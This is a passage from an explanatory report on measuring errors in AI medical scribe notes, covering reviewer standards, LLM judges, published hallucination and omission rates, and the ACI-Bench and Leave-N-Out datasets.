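Under these definitions, "Peptic ulcer disease" looks like a questionable inference, because the doctor was still testing and reflux was also plausible. "Suspected peptic ulcer" would probably count as reasonable. The five-tier scheme accepts both versions, so a scribe's developers can't learn from it that adding "suspected" would have fixed the problem. Researchers at Amazon also label inference separately in their error data.

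A separate scale grades the likely harm from an unsupported claim as minimal, moderate or major. This is useful because an inference about a drug allergy can have very different consequences from an equally weak inference about a knee.

It is hard to decide what "most clinicians" would infer. Abridge gives the example of a note that mentions diabetes after a conversation about continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, which it considers a reasonable inference. Doctors also prescribe metformin to some people with prediabetes, so a careful reviewer might hesitate to accept even this inference. Abridge concedes that clinicians may disagree about whether a particular inference is reasonable.

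Abridge has trained a model to grade the support for each claim. The company says the model caught 97% of unsupported claims in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model. Abridge doesn't report a false-alarm rate or break the result down by label, so the 97% figure doesn't show whether the model can separate reasonable inferences from questionable ones.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to Fox and colleagues' study of three scribes, includes a judge prompt that handles doubtful cases without grading them. The prompt tells the judge to accept anything a reader could reasonably infer from context but to flag "substantive over-reach", such as treating a diagnosis as settled when the doctor was still evaluating it, giving a quantity or duration that the patient did not give, or adding a qualifier that changes the clinical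 meaning. In the stomach-pain note, a judge following these instructions would seem to flag the ulcer diagnosis, the pack-years and "frequently", but accept "emesis". The judge has to determine whether a clinician would understand the patient differently from the note than from the transcript.

The note itself could also mark which statements are inferred. Bahamonde (2026), a physician, writes in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that AI hallucinations blur the differences between what was observed, inferred and verified. An AI scribe could write "possible peptic ulcer, not stated by the clinician" and leave the doctor to confirm or delete it. That would save the doctor some writing without attributing to them a judgement they hadn't made, provided they read the line before signing.

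### Whether reviewers can agree on the labels

People can apply graded labels consistently when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well LLMs support clinical claims with quotations, two annotators labelled 70 claims as fully supported, partially supported or not supported by the accompanying quotation. They agreed on 64, but comparing a claim with one quotation is easier than deciding what a whole consultation implies.

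Reviewers agree less on harder judgements. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether alleged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of reviewers from a panel of 12 judged whether 117 planted errors were clinically meaningful, and agreed on 69.2% of them. The panel included medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist as well as doctors. Judging whether an error is clinically meaningful is closer to Abridge's severity scale than to its support labels, so severity may be no easier to agree on than inference.

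LLM judges also seem to disagree about which claims are unsupported. Omi Health (2026), in *Clinical SOAP Note Evaluation*, adapted Abridge's labels to compare models, including its own, on 300 synthetic consultations. Three LLM judges assessed each note. For notes by GPT-5.2, they counted an average of 0.114 major unsupported claims per note, or about one for every nine notes. But at least two of the three judges found a major unsupported claim in only 4.0% of the consultations, which suggests that many of the claims were flagged by only one judge. No clinicians reviewed the verdicts, so the benchmark can't show which judge was right.

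To test the inference-aware view convincingly, several clinicians with no stake in the product would independently label every claim in the same set of notes, without seeing the judge's answers. The researchers would report agreement claim by claim, and separately for translations, inferences and additions, because easy translations could otherwise hide disagreement about the rest. If the clinicians mostly agreed on which inferences were sound, developers could hold a judge to that standard. Otherwise, each reviewer would interpret an instruction to accept whatever "a trained clinician" would infer differently.

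For the Assessment and Plan, researchers could also ask the doctor who held the consultation. Only he knows whether he suspected an ulcer and whether he meant to refer the patient if the treatment failed.

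## The view that an error rate can be read only with its review standard

Asking that doctor would settle whether he suspected an ulcer, but careful reviewers might still disagree about whether "Peptic ulcer disease", written without "suspected", is an error worth counting. Fox and colleagues argue that neither the stricter nor the more lenient standard has special authority. In their view, an error rate depends on the reviewer as well as the scribe, so a hospital that reads "31% of notes contain an error" needs to know what instructions the reviewers followed.

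They measured how much the instructions matter by reviewing part of their own audit of three commercial scribes a second time.

### The same alleged errors under a different instruction

In the audit, one language model proposed errors and a panel of models tried to refute them. For the experiment, the team drew 115 of the 565 notes, which contained 1,295 of the proposed errors. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that had served on the panel, then judged each of those errors again with the same note, transcript and settings. The new prompt changed only the review instruction and its closing question, and a software check would have stopped the run if anything else in the prompt had differed.

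Under the old instruction, the model had to refute an alleged error "if at all defensible" and reject it when uncertain. Paraphrase, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and clinically immaterial differences did not count as errors. Under the new instruction, the model had to judge as an informal reviewer would before signing the note, and keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

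Fox and colleagues call the first instruction strict and the second lenient. The names are confusing because a strict standard for notes leads to more errors being counted, but their strict reviewer counts fewer. That reviewer is harder to convince that an alleged error is real, so "sceptical" is a better description.

| Reviewer and instruction | Alleged errors upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one, of 115 |
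|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, sceptical | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5, sceptical | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Full panel, sceptical | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 still upheld every alleged error it had upheld before, plus 902 it had previously rejected. As a result, almost every note had at least one upheld error.

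The choice of model had a smaller but still considerable effect. Under the same sceptical instruction, GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model on the panel, flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Both models were allowed to accept justified inference, so two reviewers can agree about inference in principle and still report very different error rates.

The panel made little difference. Adding GPT-5.5 and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 raised the share of alleged errors upheld by one percentage point, a change that chance could explain. The panel upheld 38 alleged errors that Claude Opus 5 alone had not, and did not uphold 25 that it had. It flagged the same number of notes as Claude Opus 5 alone, though five of them were different. Readers therefore learn more about the resulting error rate from the review prompt than from a statement that "three models checked every finding."

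The instruction also changed which errors and products looked worst. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Under the panel, the share of alleged errors upheld was four and a half times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient instruction the gap shrank to 1.2 times, and Scribes B and C changed places. (Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products under either instruction.)

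The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. The sceptical prompt asks whether a discrepancy is real, while the lenient prompt asks whether it is worth reporting to the note's author. The prompts also differ in what the model should do when unsure, so nobody can tell how much of the 70-point gap comes from each difference. The lenient figures come from a single pass by one model over errors it had proposed itself. Fox and colleagues don't present either figure as the true rate.

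### What the published rates count

Other studies also use different reviewers, and often different denominators. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sentence-by-sentence check. Fifty doctors compared 450 LLM-written notes with transcripts of mock British consultations. Two doctors read each sentence of a note and marked it as hallucinated if the transcript gave no evidence for it, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a vendor.

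Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians in California to rate drafts from their own clinics, typically about four hours after the visit. Their survey defined a hallucination as information that was inaccurate and had not been discussed. A correct blood pressure that nobody read aloud would count as a hallucination for Asgari and colleagues' doctors but not for these physicians. The survey defined an omission as anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included if writing the note without AI.

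Several audits report the proportion of errors that were omissions. For Biro's *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, junior doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial scribes and flagged the errors, and two reviewers then sorted them. Fox and colleagues also cite Anderson and colleagues, who played 14 simulated consultations to five scribes, and Kernberg and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts.

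Surveys count the people who report errors. The outpatient trial in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* asked staff whether they had seen hallucinations, and *Ambient AI in primary care* asked British GPs how often they found errors.

| Study | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% hallucinated, 44% of those major | 12,999 note sentences |
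| Asgari and colleagues | 3.45% omitted, 17% of those major | 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% with a hallucination, 18% with an omission | 356 notes |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% with any verified error | 565 notes |
| Biro | 83% and 54% omissions | 66 and 61 errors, one set per scribe |
| Anderson and colleagues | 76.3% omissions | All errors found |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 86.3% omissions | All errors found |
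| Outpatient trial | 47% had seen hallucinations | 43 staff |
| *Ambient AI in primary care* | 44% find errors in 10–30% of documentation | 141 GPs using a scribe |

### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.47% sounds negligible beside 31.3%, but the two are closer than they look. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, and one error makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that a 27-sentence note contains at least one is:

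1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁷ ≈ 0.33

A 27-sentence note has about a one in three chance of containing a hallucination, or about 16% if only major hallucinations count. At 29 sentences, the average length of Asgari and colleagues' notes, the chance of any hallucination is 35%. A vendor could advertise any of these figures from the same data.

The match with Fox and colleagues' 31.3% is partly luck, because their figure counts omissions and misplaced text as well as hallucinations. Assuming that errors are independent also tends to overestimate the share of affected notes, because errors often cluster. If the roughly 265 distinct errors Fox and colleagues found had been scattered at random over the 565 notes, they would have affected about 37% of them, six points more than the team found.

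Errors clustered in Asgari and colleagues' data too, for a different reason. Their 1.47% rate pools 18 experiments of 25 notes each, which used different prompts and methods. One experiment, which broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations, while another, with a structured prompt, produced nine. The pooled rate covers a series of prototypes, including some the team abandoned, so it may not apply to any product a clinic could buy.

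Rules about which errors count as significant can change a reported error rate just as much. Taylor and colleagues report that 94.7% of their notes were free of significant errors, defined as those the physician rated 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5. But only 68% had no quality concerns at all. Doctors reading their own drafts had concerns about the other 32%, again about one note in three.

### Why the omission figures disagree

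Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in the human audits and 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' census. The scribes in the census did not necessarily leave out less, because the omission share also depends on how many errors of other kinds the reviewers found. If a scribe stopped inventing things, its omission share would rise even if it left out no more than before.

The panel also had an unusual rule that a fact did not count as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note. When Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 alleged omissions that the panel had rejected, they found that it had rejected ten for this reason. Under this rule, a penicillin allergy missing from the allergy list is not an omission if it appears in the Plan, although it would be under an annotation scheme that requires each fact in a particular place. The sample is small, and a clinician who reviewed some of these rejections could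 not properly check the rule because most of the items showed only part of the note.

The two omission rates are similar when both are measured per note. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, compared with 18% for Taylor and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the two scribe populations are alike, because the reviewers were so different, but it shows that much of the apparent conflict came from comparing a share of errors with a share of notes.

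Reviewers do not account for every difference between studies, because the products themselves also differ. The same reviewers applied the same rules to Biro's two scribes, and the scribes' omission shares were still 29 points apart.

### Surveys and trials

In the outpatient trial, 47% of staff said they had seen hallucinations. This figure cannot be compared with a rate per note, because one bad draft in 16 weeks was enough for a "yes". About a fifth of those who said yes reported that hallucinations were frequent. These reports could be accurate, and so could the average score of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination that a senior clinician on the project team gave 18 of the scribe's notes after checking them against their transcripts.

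The 47% could even be low. The median clinician used the scribe about twice a week, or roughly 32 times during the trial. If 11.5% of drafts had contained a hallucination, as in Taylor and colleagues' clinics, nearly every clinician would have encountered one. This scribe may have hallucinated less often, or half the staff may have missed hallucinations in their drafts, and a survey can't establish which.

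In the GP survey, each doctor decided what counted as an error. Of the users, 52% rated the errors they found as insignificant or minor, and 41% corrected nearly all their generated documentation, which suggests that many corrections concern wording or layout.

Large trials have not filled the gap. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* describes a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians and 72,369 patient encounters. The trial was large enough to detect a 9.5% reduction in documentation time for one of the scribes, but it did not audit the notes for accuracy. Instead, it relied on clinicians, who reported that significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

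### How much clinicians disagree

In the study mentioned earlier, ten clinicians judging flagged errors reached an agreement of only 0.24 on a measure called Gwet's AC1. The study is *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (Bergman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Fox and colleagues cite. Clinicians would need to agree more closely on what counts as an error before researchers could use their verdict as the standard for judging other reviewers.

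AC1 corrects for chance agreement between reviewers. Its formula is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the average share of items on which two reviewers agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, estimated from how often reviewers give each answer. With two possible answers, C is at most one half, so a score of 0.24 means that pairs of clinicians agreed on at most 62% of the flags on average, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

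The result is poor even by AC1, a forgiving measure of agreement. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic, gives low scores when reviewers mostly choose the same answer, a problem AC1 largely avoids. The two main models on Fox and colleagues' panel agreed on 86.2% of alleged errors, mostly by rejecting them, and their kappa was 0.44 while their AC1 was about 0.82. An agreement figure therefore also needs to be reported with the formula used to calculate it.

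A second 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, also cited by Fox and colleagues, compares one scribe's notes with clinicians' own notes on 385 paired consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians reading the same notes without help found errors in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues all work for the scribe's vendor, which would benefit from the lower figure, but they published both.

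The automated reviewer may have reported errors that weren't there, or the clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the errors. The second explanation is plausible, because finding an error in a fluent note is harder than confirming one already pointed out, as Fox and colleagues' two clinicians did for 45 of 46 alleged errors. "Clinician-reviewed" could mean that clinicians looked for errors themselves or that they checked errors already flagged. *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, from Suki, another company in the field, reports that its raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination in 84 pairs of notes.

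### Are some standards better for patients?

A clinician could fairly object that this view is too even-handed about review standards. A reviewer who lets an invented aspirin allergy pass is worse for patients than one who catches it, and one who flags 96.5% of notes is little use either, because nobody would keep reading the warnings. The clinician could argue that if some standards protect patients better than others, the error rate under the best standard is the real one and the other rates are wrong.

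On this view, the best standard depends on what the review is for. A doctor about to sign a note needs to see the few errors that could hurt someone. A developer revising a template also wants to know that examination findings are repeatedly placed under the wrong heading. They need different standards, which will produce different error rates for the same notes without either rate being wrong.

Ranking standards by harm also requires reviewers to agree about harm, and they don't. Asgari and colleagues' doctors called 44% of hallucinations major. Fox and colleagues' models graded 77% of verified findings critical under a similar definition, although they had already filtered out much of the trivial material. When two clinicians regraded samples of those findings, one disagreed with the models on four of 20 and graded all four higher, while the other disagreed on three of 12 and graded all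 three lower. In a talk, *Inside 847 Production Clinical AI Notes* (2026), Fox argues that assessing an error's importance depends on tacit expert judgement that changes with the case.

Still, the objection is partly right. The experiment shows that the error count changes with the instruction, but not that every instruction is equally good. To compare instructions, researchers would need to know which errors clinicians correct before signing and which of the rest affect care, and none of these studies followed patients. The lenient reviewer did keep all 134 errors that the panel had upheld, so a buyer who distrusts both standards can at least start with those, since they count as errors under both.

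### What to publish beside a rate

NHS England's guidance tells organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but according to Fox and colleagues it sets no standard for measuring that rate. A supplier could therefore give almost any figure in the table above. One vendor they cite reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted only major or critical gaps as defects. The clinicians who have to catch the remaining errors get no clearer instructions. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found that official guidance documents on scribes differ in what they expect a clinician's check to detect.

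*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, puts the range of published hallucination rates at 1.47% to 61.6%. For a reader to make sense of such a range, each study would have to publish:

- the exact prompt or written instructions that its reviewers followed;
- the labels they could choose, including whether inference counts as support and whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing;
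- the rule for grading severity, and whether the headline leaves out minor errors;
- what the rate divides by, and how many errors of each kind the reviewers looked for.

The individual verdicts also matter because others can use them to recount the errors under a different rule. Fox and colleagues released theirs and reported that their model calls cost about $530 for 565 notes. A hospital could run the same procedure on its own consultations. With a sample of 115 notes, however, the error rate would be uncertain by roughly eight percentage points either way, so the hospital could not distinguish two scribes whose rates were ten points apart.

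Reviewers should also apply the same rules to notes that clinicians wrote themselves. In one vendor's comparison, cited by Fox and colleagues, reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. Without the physicians' figure, a reader would probably have blamed the AI scribe for the whole 31%. Some of the hallucinations reported in physicians' notes may be mistakes, and some may be facts that the doctors knew from the chart.

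## ACI-Bench and the error datasets built from it

To test a detector, researchers need conversations, notes on them and a list of the wrong statements in the notes. Clinics rarely record consultations, and the recordings are too private to share easily, so public research depends heavily on staged consultations. Much of this research uses ACI-Bench, the source of some of the consultations in Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes. ACI-Bench has conversations and notes but no list of errors, so in 2025 a team at Amazon built two datasets from it to provide one.

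### The 207 consultations

Yim and colleagues at Microsoft, the University of Washington and the speech-recognition company Nuance built ACI-Bench from material first produced for marketing demonstrations. It pairs 207 conversations with reference notes. The conversations come in three styles, which differ in how the doctor gets information into the note.

| Style | Number | What the doctor does | Who created the conversation | Transcript |
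|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant | 55 | Gives a device commands, such as "Hey Dragon show me the diabetes labs" | Medical experts | Human |
| Virtual scribe | 40 | Introduces the patient beforehand and may dictate the examination or plan afterwards to a separate scribe, human or automated | Medical experts | Human and automatic |
| Natural conversation | 112 | Just talks to the patient | A doctor and a lay volunteer, role-playing from a list of symptoms | Automatic, with a hand-corrected version |

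The style probably affects how hard a note is to check. A doctor who dictates the examination to a scribe says the findings aloud, so a detector can look for them in the transcript. In natural conversation, the doctor may listen to the patient's chest and say nothing about it, so an accurate line under Objective would have no support in the transcript.

An automatic system drafted the 207 reference notes, and medical scribes, doctors and other experts checked and rewrote them. The average conversation has 1,302 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in 55 turns, and the average note has 490 tokens in 49 sentences. Yim and colleagues divide the notes into four parts: Subjective, examination, results, and a combined Assessment and Plan. All the notes have a Subjective part and an Assessment and Plan, 201 have an examination and 159 have results. They use 67 consultations for training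 models and 20 for tuning them. The other 120 form three test sets, which two note-writing competitions used in 2023.

The demonstration notes also contained invented details, such as blood pressures, meant to look as if they came from the patient's electronic record. Four annotators with medical backgrounds marked text that the conversation did not support, and a program deleted it. The annotators' markings overlapped well, with an F1 of 0.85.

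ACI-Bench deliberately kept some unsupported details in its reference notes because the notes would have read badly without them. These include patients' names and ages, the year in a date when the speakers gave only the month, "type II" after "diabetes" and "of the head" after "MRI". A strict detector that flags an age nobody mentioned is right, but a test that assumes the reference notes contain no unsupported details will count the flag as a false alarm.

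### Why so many studies use it

When ACI-Bench appeared, the larger collections of paired conversations and notes belonged to companies. Nuance had used about 802,000 pairs and Abridge 6,862, but outsiders could not test their own methods on either collection. Yim and colleagues found only two comparable public datasets, PriMock57 and MTS-Dialog.

| | ACI-Bench | PriMock57 | MTS-Dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
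| Size | 207 full visits | 57 full visits | About 1,700 excerpts |
| Average conversation | 1,302 tokens | 1,489 tokens | 142 tokens |
| Average note | 490 tokens | 161 tokens | 48 tokens |

For PriMock57, Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues (2022) recorded seven clinicians holding remote consultations with 57 actors. Each actor studied a card describing a patient with a common complaint, such as a urinary infection or migraine. The consultations averaged about nine minutes. The dataset includes the audio, transcripts typed by people, and the clinician's SOAP note, which is usually very compressed. One note on hearing loss records the examination as "Looks well, not in pain".

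MTS-Dialog was built in the other direction, by taking sections of clinical notes and creating a short conversation to match each one. These conversations are too short to show whether a detector can search a whole consultation for support for a statement in the note, which is the hard part of finding an addition.

ACI-Bench is useful because it has full visits with detailed notes, but its popularity means that studies that look independent often use the same role-played patients. *CARE* and the Amazon team, for example, both used notes from ACI-Bench. Researchers can also end up testing a tool on conversations they used to develop it. Fox and colleagues avoided this by excluding all 67 training consultations, which they had already used for an earlier tool.

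### A dataset for scoring note writers

Yim and colleagues designed ACI-Bench to compare programs that write notes. They gave each program the transcript and measured how closely its note resembled the reference note. One of their measures, ROUGE, counts shared words and phrases, and another, MEDCON, counts shared medical concepts. Neither measure identifies which statements in a note are wrong.

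One of Yim and colleagues' baseline programs found the training consultation whose medical concepts best matched the new one and returned that patient's note unchanged. It scored 40.5 on one version of ROUGE, close to ChatGPT's 42.5, because notes about different patients share so many headings and stock phrases.

The same problem appears in a sample consultation where the doctor says the patient has come about her right knee, and she corrects him to the left. Of the programs compared, only GPT-4 kept the correction. The program with the highest ROUGE scores in the main test wrote "right knee pain". That error is one mismatched word in the ROUGE count, but it could lead to a scan of the wrong knee.

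### Leave-N-Out: deleting the evidence

Researchers usually plant an error by changing the note. BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, changed the conversation instead. Their Leave-N-Out dataset removes N facts from the transcript and leaves the reference note as it was, so that the note now contains N facts nobody mentioned. They made it in four steps:

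1. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splits the reference note into atomic facts.
2. It selects N facts that do not overlap.
3. It rewrites the transcript to remove every mention of those facts while keeping the conversation natural.
4. Medical scribes check the new transcript and correct it where needed.

In the paper's main example, the patient has knee pain. The model replaces every reference to it in the transcript, but the note still says "knee pain", so N is 1. Another note describes a 35-year-old male with hypertension. His age, sex and hypertension are separate facts, so removing all three gives N = 3. When N is 0, the transcript is unchanged.

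The team produced 570 modified transcripts, in which the scribes corrected 428 lines, or 0.75 per transcript. That is little work for a dataset of this size, but it means the model's rewriting was not reliable on its own. If each correction was in a different transcript, three-quarters of the transcripts needed one.

One strength of the method is that the note stays the same for every value of N. A detector therefore can't succeed by noticing that a planted sentence reads oddly, and has to compare the note with the transcript.

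It covers only some kinds of error, though. Removing a fact from the conversation creates an addition, or a contradiction if the model writes something incompatible in its place. It can't create an omission, and it isn't designed to create the subtler errors that Fox and colleagues found, such as a planned test recorded as done.

N can also be lower than the number of lines that lose their support. In the invented consultation about breathlessness, suppose the model removes the patient's current dose, so she says only that she takes a water tablet every morning. The dose in "Furosemide 20 mg daily" is then unsupported. So is the dose in "Increase furosemide to 40 mg", because the doctor only said to double it. Removing one fact has affected two lines, and a detector that correctly reports both will exceed N.

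Repetition has the same effect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mapped 1,791 facts in corrected notes, including notes from ACI-Bench and PriMock57, and found that 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place.

BN and colleagues also sort the removed facts into seven categories and rate every category except "Age & Sex" as high severity. A passing symptom therefore gets the same rating as a diagnosis, while a wrong sex gets a lower one. By contrast, the severity rubric in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* rates a wrong name, or a wrong age or sex that affects care, as critical.

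### The natural set: four labels and one total

For their other dataset, BN and colleagues collected errors that models made while writing notes. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and two sizes of Llama 3.1 prompts at three levels of complexity that were meant to induce hallucinations. Clinical scribes then labelled each statement as Hallucination, Inference, Misunderstanding or No Factual Error.

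The paper neither defines the labels nor gives examples. Going by their ordinary meanings, a bad draft of the note on the breathless woman might receive these:

| Statement in the draft | What the speakers said | Likely label | Added to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | The doctor asked, and she said no | No Factual Error | No |
| Takes furosemide | She takes "the water tablet" | Inference | Yes |
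| Current dose 40 mg | She corrected herself to 20 mg | Misunderstanding | Yes |
| No known drug allergies | Nobody mentioned allergies | Hallucination | Yes |

BN and colleagues add up the first three labels to get N, so this draft has N = 3. A draft with three sensible inferences and no mistakes would also have N = 3.

The total therefore follows the strict standard, although the labels would allow a different count. A detector that accepts "furosemide" as sound inference would report two errors in the draft above and none in the draft with three sensible inferences. This would lower its score in both cases, although many clinicians would count the errors the same way. BN and colleagues don't report how many notes the set contains or how often the scribes used each label, so readers can't tell how much of the total is inference. They released part of the data, which others could recount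 without the inferences.

The natural set is closer to real use than Leave-N-Out because nobody chose where the errors would fall. But the prompts were meant to cause errors, so their frequency is a poor guide to how often any scribe on the market makes them. All four models also date from 2024, and current models may make different mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote some of the notes in the natural set, removed the facts for Leave-N-Out and ran the detectors that BN and colleagues proposed. It may therefore be unusually good at spotting its own edits, or overlook mistakes it tends to make.

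### Errors in the reference notes

Both ACI-Bench's original scoring and Leave-N-Out assume that the reference notes are accurate. In 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this assumption by having a language model compare reference notes with their transcripts. The model listed every discrepancy and marked it as material if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient. It was instructed not to penalise valid paraphrase.

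All 45 of the ACI-Bench notes it examined had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 7.1 per note.

| Kind of discrepancy in ACI-Bench notes | All | Material | Material per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 356 | 185 | 4.1 |
| Incorrect statement | 98 | 57 | 1.3 |
| Unsupported statement | 193 | 42 | 0.9 |
| Uncertainty turned into fact | 56 | 36 | 0.8 |
| Total | 703 | 320 | 7.1 |

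In the study's example of uncertainty turned into fact, a doctor says "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note records a definite diagnosis. PriMock57 did worse, with material discrepancies in all 53 notes examined and an average of 10.7 per note. Its clinicians deliberately wrote short summaries, which inflates the number of missing facts.

The true number of mistakes may well differ from 7.1. One model did the auditing under a strict rubric, and the study doesn't report that a clinician checked the individual discrepancies. Fox and colleagues' own experiment showed that the number of errors a model reports depends heavily on its instructions. More than half of the material discrepancies are missing facts, some of which a competent doctor might have left out. The unsupported statements may include the names, ages and dates that Yim and colleagues' annotators chose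 to keep.

The audit team tested its method for listing the facts in a transcript on 27 consultations that the team had written itself. The method recovered 646 of the 650 known facts. This suggests that the model can find facts, but it doesn't show that the model can judge which discrepancies matter.

Clinicians also labelled ACI-Bench's reference notes sentence by sentence for *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026). The study compared their labels with AI judges' verdicts and ruled on each disagreement, including 150 about hallucination. After these rulings, 75 of the AI flags still counted as false alarms. Most concerned ordinary clinical summary, such as standard wording for a normal examination. Six came from speech recognition or speaker identification errors, including a nonexistent 4 mg dose of Lasix (furosemide). An AI auditor working alone could well make similar mistakes, so the audit's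 count of unsupported statements may be too high.

Even if half of the material discrepancies were false alarms, three or four would remain in the average note, enough to distort any score that uses the note as an answer key. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), a set of long writing tasks for language models, scores its clinical notes this way. A model extracts the information on each of 29 checklist items from the human reference note, and a judge compares it with the information in the AI-written note.

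If the reference note leaves out a drug allergy that the patient mentioned, an AI note that includes it loses marks for precision, as if it had invented the allergy. If the reference turns "I think" into a definite diagnosis, a note that keeps the doubt may lose marks too. A model that invents the same detail as the reference gains marks. Missing facts are the most common discrepancy in the audit, so the most complete AI notes could look the most prone to hallucination. Comparing each note with the transcript instead of the reference avoids these problems.

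Leave-N-Out has a different problem, because the reference note is the text that the detector checks. The audit suggests that a note with N = 0 already contains about three material errors on average, not counting omissions. BN and colleagues judge a detector by the correlation between its output and N, where 1 is a perfect match. But a detector that found every error would report N plus the errors that were already there. If the number of old errors varies from note to note independently of N, the highest correlation it can expect is:

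σ_N / √(σ_N² + σ_E²)

Here σ_N is the standard deviation of N, a measure of how much it varies, and σ_E is the same measure for the old errors. If the two are equal, a perfect detector scores only 0.71. Low correlations on this dataset may therefore be partly due to the old errors in the notes. The ceiling is the same for every detector that looks for all the errors, so the dataset can still help rank them. Researchers could also compare a detector's output on each edited transcript with its output on the original, since the old errors would be the same in both.

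The reference notes matter much less for the natural set, where the scribes labelled notes written by the four models.

### What the data lack

None of the three public datasets contains recordings of real patients. Yim and colleagues compared 20 ACI-Bench consultations with 163 real family-medicine visits. The real visits averaged 141 sentences, compared with 80 in ACI-Bench, and a smaller share of those sentences contributed to the note (34% compared with 49%). A detector used in a real clinic therefore has more irrelevant talk to search.

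The datasets also cover a narrow range of medicine. ACI-Bench comes from a single institution, and Yim and colleagues warn that it may not represent the full range of health topics, ways of speaking or note formats. With 207 consultations, it is too small to compare a detector's performance across specialties such as cardiology and dermatology. PriMock57 covers only British primary care, and most of its actors were between 25 and 45, whereas many real patients are older and have several conditions. Both datasets are in English, so they can't show how a detector would handle a consultation in Spanish or one that needs an interpreter.

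These datasets also lack the patient's chart. In the comparison with real visits, annotators could match 95% of the sentences in ACI-Bench notes to something in the conversation, but only 84% in the real notes. Some of the unmatched sentences were headings, and others contained information that nobody had said. Yim and colleagues had deleted most such information from ACI-Bench, and they did not model the links between a note and the patient's record. If a real note lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned, the scribe may have invented it or copied it correctly from the chart. Without charts, these datasets can't test whether a detector can distinguish the two.

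## Why general-purpose detectors miss errors in clinical notes

BN and colleagues built Leave-N-Out and their natural set to test whether detectors designed for news summaries also work on clinical notes. Most did poorly, and the researchers concluded that such detectors "struggle to detect clinical hallucinations". A lack of medical knowledge can't be the only reason, because two of the leading detectors also scored low on news summaries in the same test.

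Recent clinical systems tend to use LLM judges instead of these detectors, which date from 2004 to 2024. The detectors' failures are still worth understanding because LLM judges have to process the same kind of transcript, and newer methods reuse some of the detectors' components.

### How each detector would check one sentence

Suppose the note on the breathless woman says, "She has no chest pain and takes a diuretic, 20 mg daily." Three remarks support this. The doctor asks, "Any chest pain?", the patient answers, "No", and she later says, "Just the water tablet every morning, forty milligrams, no, sorry, twenty since March." "Diuretic" means the same as "water tablet", so the sentence is accurate even under the strict standard. A good detector would accept it but reject a version that gave the dose as 40 mg.

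The oldest method is ROUGE, and its simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that two texts share. "Chest" and "pain" match the transcript, but "diuretic" doesn't. The right and wrong doses get the same score, because both 20 and 40 match if the transcript writes numbers as digits, and neither matches if it writes them as words.

BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in context. BERTScore matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. It might connect "diuretic" with "water tablet", but "20" and "40" are also likely to have similar embeddings, since both are doses.

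On clinical notes, complex automatic measures may work little better than simple ones. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five clinicians correct AI-written notes on the PriMock57 consultations, and compared their findings with 18 automatic measures. Counting the character edits needed to turn one text into another matched the clinicians' findings at least as well as BERTScore did.

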